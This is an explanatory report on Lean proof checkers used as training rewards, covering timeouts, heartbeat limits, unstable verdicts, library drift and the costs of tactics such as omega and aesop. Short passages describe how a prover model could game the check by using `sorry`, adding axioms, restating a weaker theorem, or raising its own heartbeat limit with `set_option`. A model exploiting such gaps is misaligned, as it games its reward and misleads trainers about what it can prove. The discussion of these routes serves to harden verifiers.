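# Timeouts, unstable verdicts and library changes in proof checkers used as training rewards

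## What does a proof checker check, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Its users share a library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, reports that Mathlib contains over 250,000 theorems.

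Companies and universities now train language models to write Lean proofs by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a theorem, and Lean checks each one, so no human has to mark them. An attempt that Lean accepts earns a reward, which makes similar attempts more likely. But a correct proof can sometimes fail because the check runs past a limit, gives different results on different runs, or uses a version of Mathlib other than the one the proof was written for.

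### One proof, from text to number

Suppose a model has to prove that 2ab is never greater than a² + b² when a and b are real numbers. It might write this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the next states the theorem, and everything after `by` is the proof. Here the proof is a single tactic, `nlinarith`. A tactic is a command that transforms the current goal (the proposition still to prove), and this one searches for a way to derive an inequality from others already known. The square brackets contain a hint, a Mathlib lemma which implies that the square of a − b is never negative. The theorem follows from multiplying out that square.

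Lean processes such a file one command at a time, in the stages described in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. During the next stage, elaboration, Lean translates the convenient notation that people and models write into a much smaller core language and fills in what the notation leaves implicit, such as the fact that `2` means a real number here. Lean also runs the tactics during elaboration, so this is when `nlinarith` searches for a proof. If the search succeeds, it produces a proof term, which is a complete formal proof in the core language.

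The kernel then checks the proof term. It is a small program that applies the rules of Lean's logic and does none of the searching. Every proof term has to pass the kernel, so nobody needs to trust the tactics. If a bug made `nlinarith` produce a faulty term, the kernel would reject it. During this process, Lean adds entries to a message log, each with a severity of information, warning or error.

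During training, another program, the harness, sends the proofs to Lean, enforces limits and turns the answer into a reward. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness built for reinforcement learning. The server keeps a pool of Lean processes with Mathlib already in memory, hands each incoming proof to an idle process and returns Lean's messages. Each process runs a REPL (read-eval-print loop), an interface that takes Lean code and replies in a structured text format. In the examples in Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, an error is an entry in the reply with its severity set to "error". If Lean accepts the proof of the theorem above, the reply contains no such entry.

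Lean can report no errors even when the required theorem has not been proved. It has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which draws only a warning. A model could also add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, or prove a weaker theorem under the same name. The strict checking tool that Xin and colleagues describe therefore rejects `sorry`, any axiom outside a short list, and any theorem that does not match the one set. The system in *Aristotle* (2025) searches for a proof step by step, then writes the result to a self-contained file and runs the whole file through Lean again to catch kernel errors and check which axioms the proof used.

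These precautions can also reject valid proofs. The harness in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) compares the printed form of the theorem with the expected one, and the paper notes that renaming variables alone can make the comparison fail.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if the proof passes the Lean verifier and 0 otherwise.

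### What the model does with the number

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a piece of text). A rollout is one attempt sampled from the policy, here one complete proof. The reward is the number assigned to that rollout. After each batch of rollouts, the training program adjusts the policy so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable.

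"Good" needs a standard of comparison, since an accepted proof of an easy theorem tells the trainer little. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in both of these training studies, takes the standard from the model's other attempts at the same problem. Milikic and colleagues sample eight rollouts for each of 128 problems, so one training step needs verdicts on 1,024 proofs. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which Kim and Yun write as

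$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group of rollouts for that problem. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout's tokens up and a negative one pushes it down. Since the group mean enters every advantage, a reward wrongly withheld from one rollout also shifts the others.

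Researchers evaluate training by testing the model on fixed sets of theorems. Two that recur throughout the literature are miniF2F and ProofNet. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts 488 olympiad-level problems in miniF2F and 371 undergraduate-level problems in ProofNet. The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems on which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. It can rise steeply with k. Before any reinforcement learning, the prover of Milikic and colleagues scored 53.8% on miniF2F at pass@1 and 72.8% at pass@32. Lean decides these scores too, so a correct proof that fails its check can lower a benchmark result as well as a reward.

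### Why a rejection proves so little

There are many more points at which a correct proof can be wrongly rejected than at which a false one can be wrongly accepted. A correct proof passes only if the parser, every tactic, the kernel and the harness all succeed, while accepting a false one requires an error in the kernel or in the few checks around it.

Acceptance is thus strong evidence, but only of something narrow. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, presents Comparator as the gold standard among checking tools. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package site, Comparator guarantees that the accepted theorem has the same statement as the one set, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepted it. This doesn't guarantee that the formal statement captures the intended problem, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many benchmark statements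 that do not. The software around the kernel can also have bugs. They describe one in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a tactic report success without a theorem that had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

A rejection shows only that this text, on this version of Lean and Mathlib and within this budget, did not yield a proof that the kernel accepted. The theorem may still be true, and the text may even be a correct proof of it. For example, Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds per proof in training and Milikic and colleagues allowed 60, so a correct proof that takes 40 seconds would earn 0 under the first limit and 1 under the second.

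A search needs some limit because an observer can't distinguish one that will finish in a minute from one that will never finish. According to the Lean documentation, it is also possible to construct input that makes the kernel run forever, but in practice nobody can distinguish this from slowness, which is what users actually encounter.

Mathematicians have good reason to accept the imbalance. Rute (2025), in a post on the Lean community's chat forum about what a secure proof-checking tool should do, accepted a few false negatives on unsupported cases but no false positives. A person whose proof fails can read the error, raise the limit or fix a name, and try again. In a training run, nobody reads the error, and the model learns from the failure as a reward of 0.

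### Three verdicts, two rewards

A check on a proof attempt has three possible outcomes. If Lean finishes, the verdict is valid when the proof passes and invalid when Lean reports an error. The verdict is missing if the harness stops the check or the Lean process crashes before returning a result. A reward of 1 for valid and 0 for everything else does not distinguish an invalid verdict from a missing one.

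Milikic and colleagues report that Lean returned a verdict on 23,489 of 24,576 rollouts, and that 63.9% of those 23,489 were valid. Another 870 timed out, and 217 contained no Lean code to check. When they built a data set of labelled proofs, they left out timeouts because a timeout gives no label. In training with Lean's verdicts alone, a timeout earned no reward, and their settings also list a penalty of 0.02 for it. Leaving out an example does a data set little harm, but a training step needs a number for every rollout, and 0 is a convenient choice.

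A timeout in Lean can also count as either an invalid or a missing verdict, depending on which of two limits the proof exceeds. The harness imposes a wall-clock limit, measured in seconds. Lean has an internal limit measured in heartbeats, a unit of work that the Lean Language Reference's *Timing* defines by the number of small memory allocations. When a proof exceeds the internal limit, Lean stops and reports an error. One such error, quoted in Robert (2025), *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, opens with "tactic 'simp' failed, nested error" and only then mentions a timeout and a maximum of 200,000 heartbeats.

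Harnesses tend to classify messages by severity, not wording. For example, lean_interact, a Python package for running Lean, collects every message with severity "error" into one list, so heartbeat timeouts appear alongside genuine mistakes. Wall-clock timeouts are reported differently. Axiom Math's *Tool Troubleshooting* explains that the AXLE service returns Lean's own errors in a field for compiler messages, but when a proof exceeds its time limit (120 seconds by default), the whole request fails with a separate error named LeanTimeout.

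| What happened | What the harness receives | Verdict | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepted the proof | No error | Valid | 1 |
| A step of the proof is wrong | An error from Lean | Invalid | 0 |
| The proof cites a lemma that this version lacks | An error from Lean | Invalid | 0 |
| Lean reached its heartbeat limit | An error from Lean | Invalid | 0 |
| The harness reached its wall-clock limit | A timeout, no answer from Lean | Missing | 0 |
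| The Lean process crashed or ran out of memory | A failure, no answer from Lean | Missing | 0 |

A published count of timeouts may therefore leave out every proof that ran out of heartbeats. For their labelled data, Milikic and colleagues compiled each candidate with a budget of 800,000 heartbeats and labelled it invalid if compilation failed. Any correct proof that needed more heartbeats was presumably labelled invalid too, with nothing to show that it had run out.

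Finer-grained rewards may not avoid the problem. Kim and Yun score individual tactics as well as whole proofs. In a failed proof, they treat the first tactic with an error, and everything after it, as wrong. If Lean attached a heartbeat error to a sound tactic that needs a lot of computation, this rule would presumably penalise that tactic and the rest of the proof.

### False negatives, unstable verdicts and brittle proofs

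In this report, a proof is correct if Lean would accept it as a proof of the right statement, given enough time and the library version that the proof targets. A false negative is a correct proof that receives no reward. For example, a rollout might prove a difficult inequality with one `nlinarith` call whose search takes 70 seconds. A harness with a 60-second limit would stop the check, and the proof would receive a reward of 0.

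If the search takes 58 seconds on an idle machine and 63 on a busy one, and the time limit falls between the two, the same text can get a valid verdict in one run and a missing verdict in the next, even on the same version of the same software. The verdict is then unstable, and the model's reward depends on what else the machine was doing.

Version drift is a change in Lean or Mathlib that alters whether a fixed text passes. It can cause problems even when verdicts are stable. If Mathlib's maintainers renamed the lemma `sq_nonneg` and dropped the old name, the proof of `two_ab` would fail on every run, although its mathematics would still be correct. Each run would end in a fraction of a second with an error about an unknown name.

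A brittle proof is a correct proof that can fail the check after a small change to the library, a tactic's behaviour or the budget. Brittleness is a property of the proof's text, so a brittle proof can still pass and earn a reward. The 58-second proof is brittle even when it passes. The proof of `two_ab` finishes well within any ordinary time limit, but it would fail if the library no longer contained `sq_nonneg`.

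The cause of a real failure is not always this clear. In *(deterministic) timeout* (Lavino, 2024), a Lean user reports that code that "used to run just fine" now exceeds the heartbeat limit, even though it has not been edited. The first reply asks whether one of the definitions involved had changed. If so, a change in the library caused the failure, although the error message named a resource limit.

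## How can a resource limit reject a correct proof?

Lean limits its own work in heartbeats, and the harness limits Lean's running time in seconds. A correct proof can exceed either limit while staying well within the other. Lean also caps some kinds of work separately, and the machine has limited memory.

### What a heartbeat counts

Dorais (2021, *Heartbeats*) asked on the Lean forum what a heartbeat measures. De Moura replied that it measures small memory allocations, in thousands. Lean allocates a little memory whenever it builds an expression, so a tactic that tries many rewrites uses up heartbeats quickly. Mario Carneiro, another participant, described the heartbeat as a more deterministic substitute for a time limit, since it doesn't depend directly on processor speed.

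The internal counter goes up by one for each allocation, but the number a user sets with `set_option maxHeartbeats` is in thousands. Programmers should therefore divide the internal count by 1,000 before comparing the two, according to the documentation of Lean's heartbeat functions. The default limit of 200,000 heartbeats allows 200 million small allocations. Proving 42 = 6 × 7 by direct computation takes about 51 heartbeats, according to Mathlib's documentation, so the default limit is almost 4,000 times as large.

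In *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, a discussion begun by Morrison (2023), Kyle Miller explained that the counter belongs to one thread (a single line of execution within a program). It also goes up when Lean compares expressions, and it never goes down.

That last point seems to conflict with de Moura's statement that the counter resets before each command (a top-level item such as a definition or a theorem). Yang (2023), in *How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?*, was likewise told that it counts up across the whole file. The accounts fit together if the counter keeps running while Lean records its value at the start of each command, in a field that the documentation calls `initHeartbeats`. Lean then stops a command when

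$$n - n_0 > 1000 \times L$$

where $n$ is the current count, $n_0$ is the count at the start of the command, and $L$ is the limit that the user set.

The budget therefore applies to each command, not to the whole file. De Moura confirmed to Dorais that breaking a long proof into lemmas helps, because each lemma is a command with its own budget. So two files with the same mathematics can get different verdicts if one puts the whole argument into a single theorem.

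### Where Lean tests the limit

Lean compares the counter with the limit only when the running code calls `checkSystem`, which Lean's documentation defines as a check for cancellation followed by a check of the heartbeats. In *Execute monad with timeout*, Sebastian Ullrich replied to Aniva (2024) that the limit works if the code calls this function often enough, and that all the fundamental functions do so. Code that runs for a long time between calls can exceed the limit.

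The error message shows where the check happened. Most of the errors Protzenko (2023) reported in *what are heartbeats?* were timeouts "at 'whnf'" or "at 'isDefEq'", two of the basic operations that Lean's tactics depend on.

`whnf`, short for weak head normal form, unfolds definitions and computes only until the outermost part of an expression is visible. For example, Mathlib defines `Even n` to mean that there exists an r with n = r + r. `whnf` replaces `Even n` with that statement and leaves n = r + r as it is. The other operation, `isDefEq`, tests whether two expressions are equal by definition, unfolding names and computing on both sides where necessary. It can establish that 6 × 7 and 42 are the same number.

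Both are usually quick, but either can trigger a long series of unfoldings when definitions are deeply nested. Tactics call them so often that a timeout at `whnf` does little to identify which step of the proof was slow.

In *A question about Lean*, Kocsis (2024) reports hitting the default limit with a proof he had written by hand. He was contributing to a project on which equations imply which others, and had to verify a counterexample by working through many nested cases. Lean timed out at 200,000 heartbeats even on a step that supplied a finished term with no variables. In an earlier proof, he had avoided the problem by proving extra lemmas and rewriting with them, but this didn't work here. Another user told him to put `set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in` before the theorem, which raises the limit for that theorem alone. Kocsis chose to keep his proofs shorter and allow more heartbeats,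 and two days later the proofs were in the project's repository.

Lean users differ on how much room a limit should leave. Morrison recommends the smallest sufficient number of the form 2ᵏ × 200,000, because a small change elsewhere in the library can push a proof over a tight limit. Jireh Loreaux considered a factor of two excessive and preferred a margin of 10–20%. Carneiro regards any increase as a sign that someone should look at the proof again. These practices suit a library whose human reviewers can measure one proof and choose a limit for it, but people setting up a training harness normally have to choose the limit before the model has written anything.

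### Smaller limits inside Lean

Lean has a separate heartbeat limit for type-class search. A type class describes a kind of structure, such as an ordered field, and an instance records that a particular type, such as the real numbers, has that structure. The theorem `two_ab` needs several instances for the real numbers, and Lean finds them automatically through this search. Lean's documentation describes a version of the system check that skips the general heartbeat test for code that tracks its own heartbeats, such as type-class search.

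The `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats` option sets this limit. Dorais had to set both this option and `maxHeartbeats` to 0 to disable the two limits. A correct proof can therefore fail on one difficult search while most of the command's budget is unused, and raising `maxHeartbeats` alone does not help.

Lean also limits recursion depth. Functions such as `whnf` and `isDefEq` call themselves on the parts of an expression, and Lean counts how many of these calls are open at once. Each open call takes up space on the stack, a region of memory with a fixed size. If the stack overflows, the process crashes without returning a verdict. The depth limit is meant to stop Lean before that happens with an ordinary error, which gives a verdict of "invalid". A deeply nested but correct proof could fail either way.

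The kernel checks the proof term after elaboration, and a large term can take a long time to check. According to the same documentation, Lean can run this check as a background task that continues after the main thread has finished its work on a command. The heartbeat counter belongs to a single thread, so work on another thread would presumably not add to the main thread's count. Miller also mentions a second counter, which counts calls to a low-level function named `check_system`. It seemed to him that only the command-line option `timeout` might control it. A wall-clock limit covers the kernel's work regardless of what these counters record.

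Heartbeats are based on allocations, but limiting them is not a reliable way to control memory use. In 2022, in the discussion Dorais started, Siddhartha Gadgil asked whether he could assume 10 KB of memory per heartbeat, so that a machine with 16 GB could allow a million heartbeats. His task failed too often when the limit was too low and filled the memory when it was too high. De Moura replied that memory use per heartbeat depends on the program. A loop that repeatedly allocates and releases memory uses many heartbeats but little memory, while a program that creates a few very large arrays uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory.

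Lean has its own memory option, but it has not always worked. Dardjonova (2025), in *limiting memory used by Lean*, found that the `--memory` flag produced an error on every file in version 4.21.0. Miller suggested writing the setting as `-Dweak.max_memory`, which appeared to work. A harness that used the broken flag and counted every error as a failed proof would have rejected every proof, including correct ones.

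### How the limits nest

A training system nests these limits. A type-class search has its own budget within a command, the command has a heartbeat budget, and the harness sets a time limit in seconds for the command or the whole proof. The check runs in a worker process that shares the machine's memory with other workers. A proof must stay within every limit to be judged valid.

The heartbeat limit and the time limit can disagree in both directions. Take a harness that allows 200,000 heartbeats per command and 60 seconds per proof, and suppose that Lean gets through 10,000 heartbeats per second on its machine. (This rate is invented for the example. The real one varies with the proof and the hardware.)

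Proof A consists of five lemmas and a final theorem. Each of these six commands takes 130,000 heartbeats, or 13 seconds, which is comfortably within Lean's per-command limit. But the whole file needs 78 seconds, so the harness stops the check during the fifth command. At that point Lean has found no error, but it has not returned a verdict.

Proof B is a single theorem that takes 250,000 heartbeats, or 25 seconds. Lean stops it after 20 seconds and reports an error, so the verdict is "invalid". The proof needed only 5 more seconds, and the harness would have allowed another 40.

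| Heartbeats per command | Seconds per proof | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 60 | Missing | Invalid |
| No limit | 60 | Missing | Valid |
| 200,000 | 90 | Valid | Invalid |
| No limit | 90 | Valid | Valid |

If the model had written B as a lemma and a theorem that each used 125,000 heartbeats, B would have passed under the original settings. Splitting a proof can therefore help it pass Lean's limit, but doesn't help with a time limit on the whole file. A harness that limits the time per command would also accept A, since no command in A takes more than 13 seconds.

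Both kinds of failure happen in practice. Kocsis's proof exceeded the heartbeat limit. Milikic and colleagues rechecked the proofs that had timed out in a set of training rollouts, raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds per proof, and found that 463 of them were valid.

### The limits that published provers use

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a prover trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. In its example prompts, the header above the theorem contains the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which removes the general heartbeat limit.

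Zero is a special value that disables the test, so Lean keeps counting heartbeats but never stops a command for using too many. A tactic can then continue until it succeeds, fails for some other reason or reaches another limit. For a long search, that is usually the harness's time limit, which is 300 seconds in the paper's evaluation. The header doesn't change the type-class heartbeat limit, so a correct proof could still exceed it.

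Removing the heartbeat limit lets proofs like B pass, but it also lets hopeless searches run longer. A tactic stuck in a loop, which the default setting would stop at 200,000 heartbeats, now occupies a processor core for the full 300 seconds. DeepSeek could handle the extra load better than most because it ran Lean for its tree search on a cluster with thousands of CPU cores. Each check had a separate process, which the system created and terminated in a sandbox. Slow proofs are also more likely to get unstable verdicts, because only the 300-second limit can stop them.

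Milikic and colleagues kept both limits when they collected their benchmark of labelled proofs, published in October 2026. They allowed each command 800,000 heartbeats, four times the default, and 180 seconds. If it runs long enough, a command that averages more than about 4,400 heartbeats per second reaches Lean's heartbeat limit first, and a slower one reaches the time limit first.

The heartbeat limit is also easier to evade than the time limit, because it is an ordinary setting in a Lean file. The group's checks reject words such as `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`, but not `set_option`. A model could apparently raise the heartbeat limit in its own proof, though it could not extend the time limit.

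| System and use | Heartbeat limit | Wall-clock limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, evaluation (ICLR 2025) | 0 (disabled) | 300 s |
| Milikic and colleagues, benchmark collection (October 2026) | 800,000 | 180 s per command |
| Milikic and colleagues, training (October 2026) | Not stated | 60 s or 13 s per proof |
| Milikic and colleagues, final evaluation (October 2026) | Not stated | 180 s per proof |

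Kim and Yun's 15-second training limit is close to the lower of the two training limits here. The evaluation limit is much longer, so a slow proof that gets no reward in training can still count as a success in the final test.

Time limits in training are short because a whole batch waits for its slowest checks. Milikic and colleagues had 64 Lean workers for 1,024 proofs, or 16 proofs per worker. If every proof ran to the limit, a 60-second limit would mean 16 minutes of checking per training step, and a 180-second limit would mean 48. Most proofs finish much sooner, so checking averaged about seven minutes with the 60-second limit, but this was still 40% of the training step. With a 13-second limit, checking time fell to about 90 seconds, but the trained model also did worse.

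More processors help only up to a point. In a separate test, the group raised throughput by 15% by going from 32 workers to 64, but by less than 1% by going on to 96. They attributed this to the slowest checks, because a batch can't end until those finish, even if other workers are idle. More workers also need more memory. The machines used to collect the benchmark had 1,008 GiB each, or just under 16 GiB per worker if split equally among 64.

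### When a new limit does not take effect

Changing the setting does not always change the limit that Lean applies. In October 2025, Robert, whose error message appeared in the previous section, was working on Lean code generated from a description of the RISC-V processor architecture. He had set the limit to 1 million heartbeats on the command line and to 1 billion at the top of the file. The error came from a nested call within the `simp` tactic and still gave the maximum as 200,000.

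Nobody in the discussion established why. One reply suggested that something had unset the option, and another that Lean might divide the limit by five in some places, which would turn 1 million into exactly 200,000. Kevin Buzzard thought the setting might have lapsed at the end of a section of the file, but he considered it a waste of time to speculate without a minimal example.

A later change to Lean offers another possible explanation. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, correction 11191 makes the heartbeat option effective inside `realizeConst`, a function that creates auxiliary declarations when Lean needs them. If Robert's nested call was creating such declarations, it could have used the default limit regardless of the limit set in the file.

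Rouquette (2025), in *RFC*, reported a similar difficulty that December with doc-gen4, a tool that produces documentation for Lean projects. He found the limit hard to override and suggested adding `maxHeartbeats` to the options that Lean treats as affecting the equations it generates for definitions. Neither case involved a training run, but a harness that raises the limit in the header could run into the same behaviour. It would then record a correct proof as invalid, and the only clue would be the number in the error message.

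Programs that call Lean's internal functions directly have also timed out unexpectedly. Topaz (2024), in *maxHeartbeats in ContextInfo.runMetaM*, set the limit to 0 in the options but still got timeouts in computations that his program started after Lean had processed the file. Eric Wieser first attributed this to a missing starting value for the counter, but later withdrew the diagnosis. Without a starting value, heartbeats already spent on the file would count against the new computation, which could exceed its limit before doing anything. Topaz worked around the problem by passing the starting value and the limit explicitly.

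A limit can also stop more than the task that exceeds it. Carneiro told Yang in 2023 that Lean 4 had no reliable way to limit a single tactic, because exceeding the global limit caused a low-level failure that a program could not dependably catch. In *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, Qian (2024) wanted to run thousands of test cases in one program, with a limit of 51,200 heartbeats for each. His code could catch a timeout and move on to the next case in version 4.13.0, but the same code did not catch it in version 4.14.0, so one slow case could end the whole evaluation.

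## Why do some tactics use so much of the budget?

A tactic that automates part of a proof is a search program. A model can call it with one word, and Lean may then try hundreds of steps before it finds the few that work. A proof's length is therefore a poor guide to how many heartbeats Lean needs to check it.

On an easy goal, automation uses little more of the budget than an explicit step. In *Is count_heartbeats broken*, a discussion started by Kudryashov (2025), Kevin Buzzard counted the heartbeats for three proofs of 2 + 2 = 4. `rfl`, which computes both sides and compares them, used 71. `tauto`, a tactic for propositional logic, used 81, and the general search tactic `aesop` used 108.

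Harder goals can use a thousand times as much of the budget. In the same discussion, Michael Stoll reported that the four-line proof of a lemma about number fields used 126,266 heartbeats, or 63% of the default limit. Mathlib's counter had at first shown only 336, apparently because parallel elaboration kept most of the work out of the count. Stoll got the higher figure by switching parallel elaboration off.

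### omega: linear arithmetic and case splits

`omega` proves linear statements about integers and natural numbers. In a linear expression, variables may be added or multiplied by fixed numbers, but not multiplied by each other. The tactic's documentation, Lean's *omega*, describes the method, which closely follows an algorithm by William Pugh.

The tactic works by contradiction. It adds the assumption that the goal is false to the hypotheses and tries to show that no whole numbers satisfy them all. It first turns each natural number into an integer that is at least 0, and each strict inequality x > y into x ≥ y + 1. It then uses equations to remove variables. Given x = y + 3, for example, it replaces x with y + 3 everywhere.

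That leaves the inequalities, from which `omega` removes one variable at a time. Suppose x has a lower bound f ≤ cx and an upper bound c′x ≤ f′, where c and c′ are positive. Multiplying the lower bound by c′ and the upper bound by c gives

$$c' f \le c\,c' x \le c f'$$

so c′f ≤ cf′, which no longer contains x. `omega` does this for every pair of a lower and an upper bound. If there are 10 of each, it replaces 20 inequalities with 100, and the next variable may multiply them again. To limit the growth, it tries to choose variables that create few new inequalities. If it reaches something impossible, such as 1 ≤ 0, it has proved the goal.

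Division and remainder by a fixed number add to this work but do not split it into cases. For x / 5, `omega` introduces a new variable q with 0 ≤ x − 5q ≤ 4, and uses x − 5q for the remainder. With coefficients such as 5, however, eliminating a variable in this way can miss a contradiction that holds for whole numbers but not for fractions. Lean's version omits the extra steps that Pugh's algorithm has for this, so `omega` can fail on a true goal, although the documentation says this appears to be relatively rare in practice.

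Subtraction causes case splits. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. In general, a − b is the ordinary difference if b ≤ a and 0 if a < b. `omega` records this choice but first looks for a contradiction without it. If that fails, it splits on the first recorded choice and tries again in each case. It treats a hypothesis of the form "P or Q" the same way. In each case, `omega` keeps its earlier work on equations but has to redo all its work on inequalities.

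To prove a ≤ (a − b) + b, `omega` assumes the opposite, s + b < a, where s stands for a − b. The first attempt fails because nothing yet connects s with a and b, so a = 1, b = 0, s = 0 is still possible. `omega` then splits the problem into two cases. If b ≤ a, then s = a − b and the assumption becomes a < a, which is impossible. If a < b, then s = 0 and the assumption becomes b < a, which contradicts a < b. The proof therefore takes three attempts, the first one and one for each case.

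Now add three such statements together, each with its own variables:

$$a + c + e \le ((a-b)+b) + ((c-d)+d) + ((e-f)+f)$$

There is no contradiction in any case until `omega` has split all three subtractions, because any subtraction that it hasn't split leaves a possible solution. It therefore makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 attempts. For n subtractions of this kind, the number is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1$$

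A longer proof can use much less of the budget. Proving a ≤ (a − b) + b as a separate lemma for each of the n pairs of variables takes three attempts per lemma. A final call can then add up the lemmas without splitting, for a total of 3n + 1 attempts.

| Subtractions | Final cases in one call | Attempts in one call | Attempts with separate lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
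| 5 | 32 | 63 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 31 |

Many goals need far fewer attempts, since `omega` stops splitting a case once it finds a contradiction there. But some users still run into the growth in attempts. In July 2024, Morrison traced one user's problem to the many disjunctions ("or" statements) in the hypotheses, and called `omega` "extremely dumb" at handling them. A month later, Morrison restated another user's slow theorem without natural-number subtraction, and `omega` proved it much faster, though still not instantly.

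The older `omega` in Lean 3 was worse in this respect. According to the mathlib3 documentation, its preprocessing doubled the size of the goal for each distinct subtraction, even when the proof didn't need the case split.

### aesop: a search over goals

`aesop` is for goals that a person would consider obvious but that take several steps to prove. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) describes it as a search with a set of rules. A rule is a tactic that either fails on a goal or replaces it with subgoals. If it leaves no subgoals, the rule has proved the goal. `aesop` comes with rules for basic logic, and library authors can register their own lemmas as rules.

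*Aesop* (Limperg, 2024), a set of slides by the tactic's developer, shows a search for a proof that A and C together imply "A and (B or C)". One rule splits the goal into A, which is a hypothesis, and "B or C". Another rule tries to prove B, but no hypothesis helps, so even this small search includes a step that contributes nothing to the finished proof. A third rule tries C and succeeds.

Limperg's user guide, *Aesop*, describes the main loop. `aesop` picks the open goal with the highest priority and simplifies it with `simp` and a set of normalisation rules. It then tries the safe rules, whose results it never reconsiders. If none applies, it tries an unsafe rule, and may return later to try others on the same goal. Each unsafe rule has a success probability, which its author estimates. The first goal has a priority of 100%, and a subgoal's priority is its parent's priority multiplied by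 the rule's probability. Applying a 50% rule twice therefore produces a goal with a priority of 25%.

The proof search tactic Aesop runs `simp` throughout its search because each new goal needs normalising. Limperg (2024), in *Aesop statistics*, measured the Aesop calls in Mathlib and found that they took about 240 milliseconds on average. Within these calls, `simp` took at least ten times as long as any other part.

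Limperg and From also compared proofs of basic facts about lists. Lean checked a version with handwritten proofs in 2.48 seconds and a version that used `aesop` in 6.25 seconds, about 2.5 times as long. The handwritten proofs were close to optimal, since they gave `simp` the exact lemmas it needed. The theorems were easy and every search succeeded, so the comparison doesn't measure how long failed searches take.

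`aesop` has its own limits. In a 2024 copy of its documentation, the defaults are 200 rule applications in total, 30 along any one branch, and 100 normalisation steps per goal. Aesop treats a branch that gets too deep as unprovable and continues elsewhere, but the whole search ends when it exceeds the total. Optional heartbeat limits for individual rules and for `simp` are off by default, so a single rule application can use up the command's entire budget.

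*Issue with Aesop* (Khovanov, 2026) gives an example where the goal was to show that if s is a sum of nonzero squares and a is not zero, then a·a + s is also a sum of nonzero squares. `aesop` used up all 200,000 heartbeats, and the error came from `simp`. Khovanov blamed a built-in rule that applies hypotheses to the goal, because it produced expressions that grew in every subgoal. After he wrote out the first two lemma applications himself, `aesop` proved both remaining goals.

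Adding a rule to the library changes the search even in proofs that don't need the rule. Suppose a proof depends on a subgoal with a priority of 50%, and someone adds a 90% rule that applies to the original goal and to every goal the rule itself creates. `aesop` would then visit goals with priorities of 90%, 81%, 73%, 66%, 59% and 53% before the useful one, and would normalise each with `simp`. Each application would also count towards the limit of 200.

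A safe rule can even block a proof. Limperg and From give the example of an unsafe rule that proves "P and Q" directly but never runs, because a safe rule has already split the goal into P and Q. A larger budget would not change that.

Some users therefore add slow rules only where they need them. Bhavik Mehta made `omega` a normalisation rule for one of his contributions to Mathlib, but considered this "absolutely not sensible" for the library in general. As a normalisation rule, `omega` could run on every goal that `aesop` visits.

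### nlinarith, simp and decide

`nlinarith` extends `linarith`, a tactic that proves linear inequalities by adding up multiples of known ones. To handle nonlinear problems, it first multiplies known inequalities in pairs. For example, it derives xy ≥ 0 from x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. It also adds the fact that each square in the problem is at least 0. It then passes everything to the linear method, which treats each product of variables, such as a²b, as a separate unknown.

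If there are m inequalities to multiply, including the negated goal, the number of products is

$$\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

because `nlinarith` also multiplies each inequality by itself. Five inequalities give 15 products, and 20 give 210. Products of longer expressions also expand into more terms, so the linear problem gains unknowns as well as inequalities. The proof of `two_ab` had one hint in square brackets. Each further hint would add a product with every inequality already present, even if the proof didn't need it.

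`simp` rewrites an expression with a large collection of lemmas until none of them applies. It tries them on every part of the expression, and if a lemma has a condition, `simp` has to prove that condition first. Some of its work is hard to predict from the goal. Gerbscheid (2025), in *dsimp simplifies proofs, which is slow*, traced one slowdown to `dsimp`, a related tactic that `simp` relies on. `dsimp` also simplified the proofs stored inside expressions, which was especially slow in category theory.

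`simp` can also loop. Limperg and From describe a hypothesis n = n + 0, which rewrites n to n + 0, while a library lemma rewrites n + 0 back to n. Using `simp only` can reduce the work, because it uses only the lemmas the author lists. In *Best practices with powerful tactics*, a discussion begun by Kirov (2025), Buzzard said that Mathlib usually accepts a plain `simp` at the end of a proof. Authors may replace it if it is slow and `simp only` is much quicker.

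`decide` proves statements that an algorithm can settle. It runs the algorithm inside Lean's logic, and if the result is "true", the computation serves as the proof. This takes little search but can take a great deal of computation. For example, the one-word proof `decide` may have to cover a million cases if the claim is about all triples of natural numbers below 100. Lean evaluates these cases by unfolding definitions, which is far slower than running compiled code.

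### Why a tactic fails

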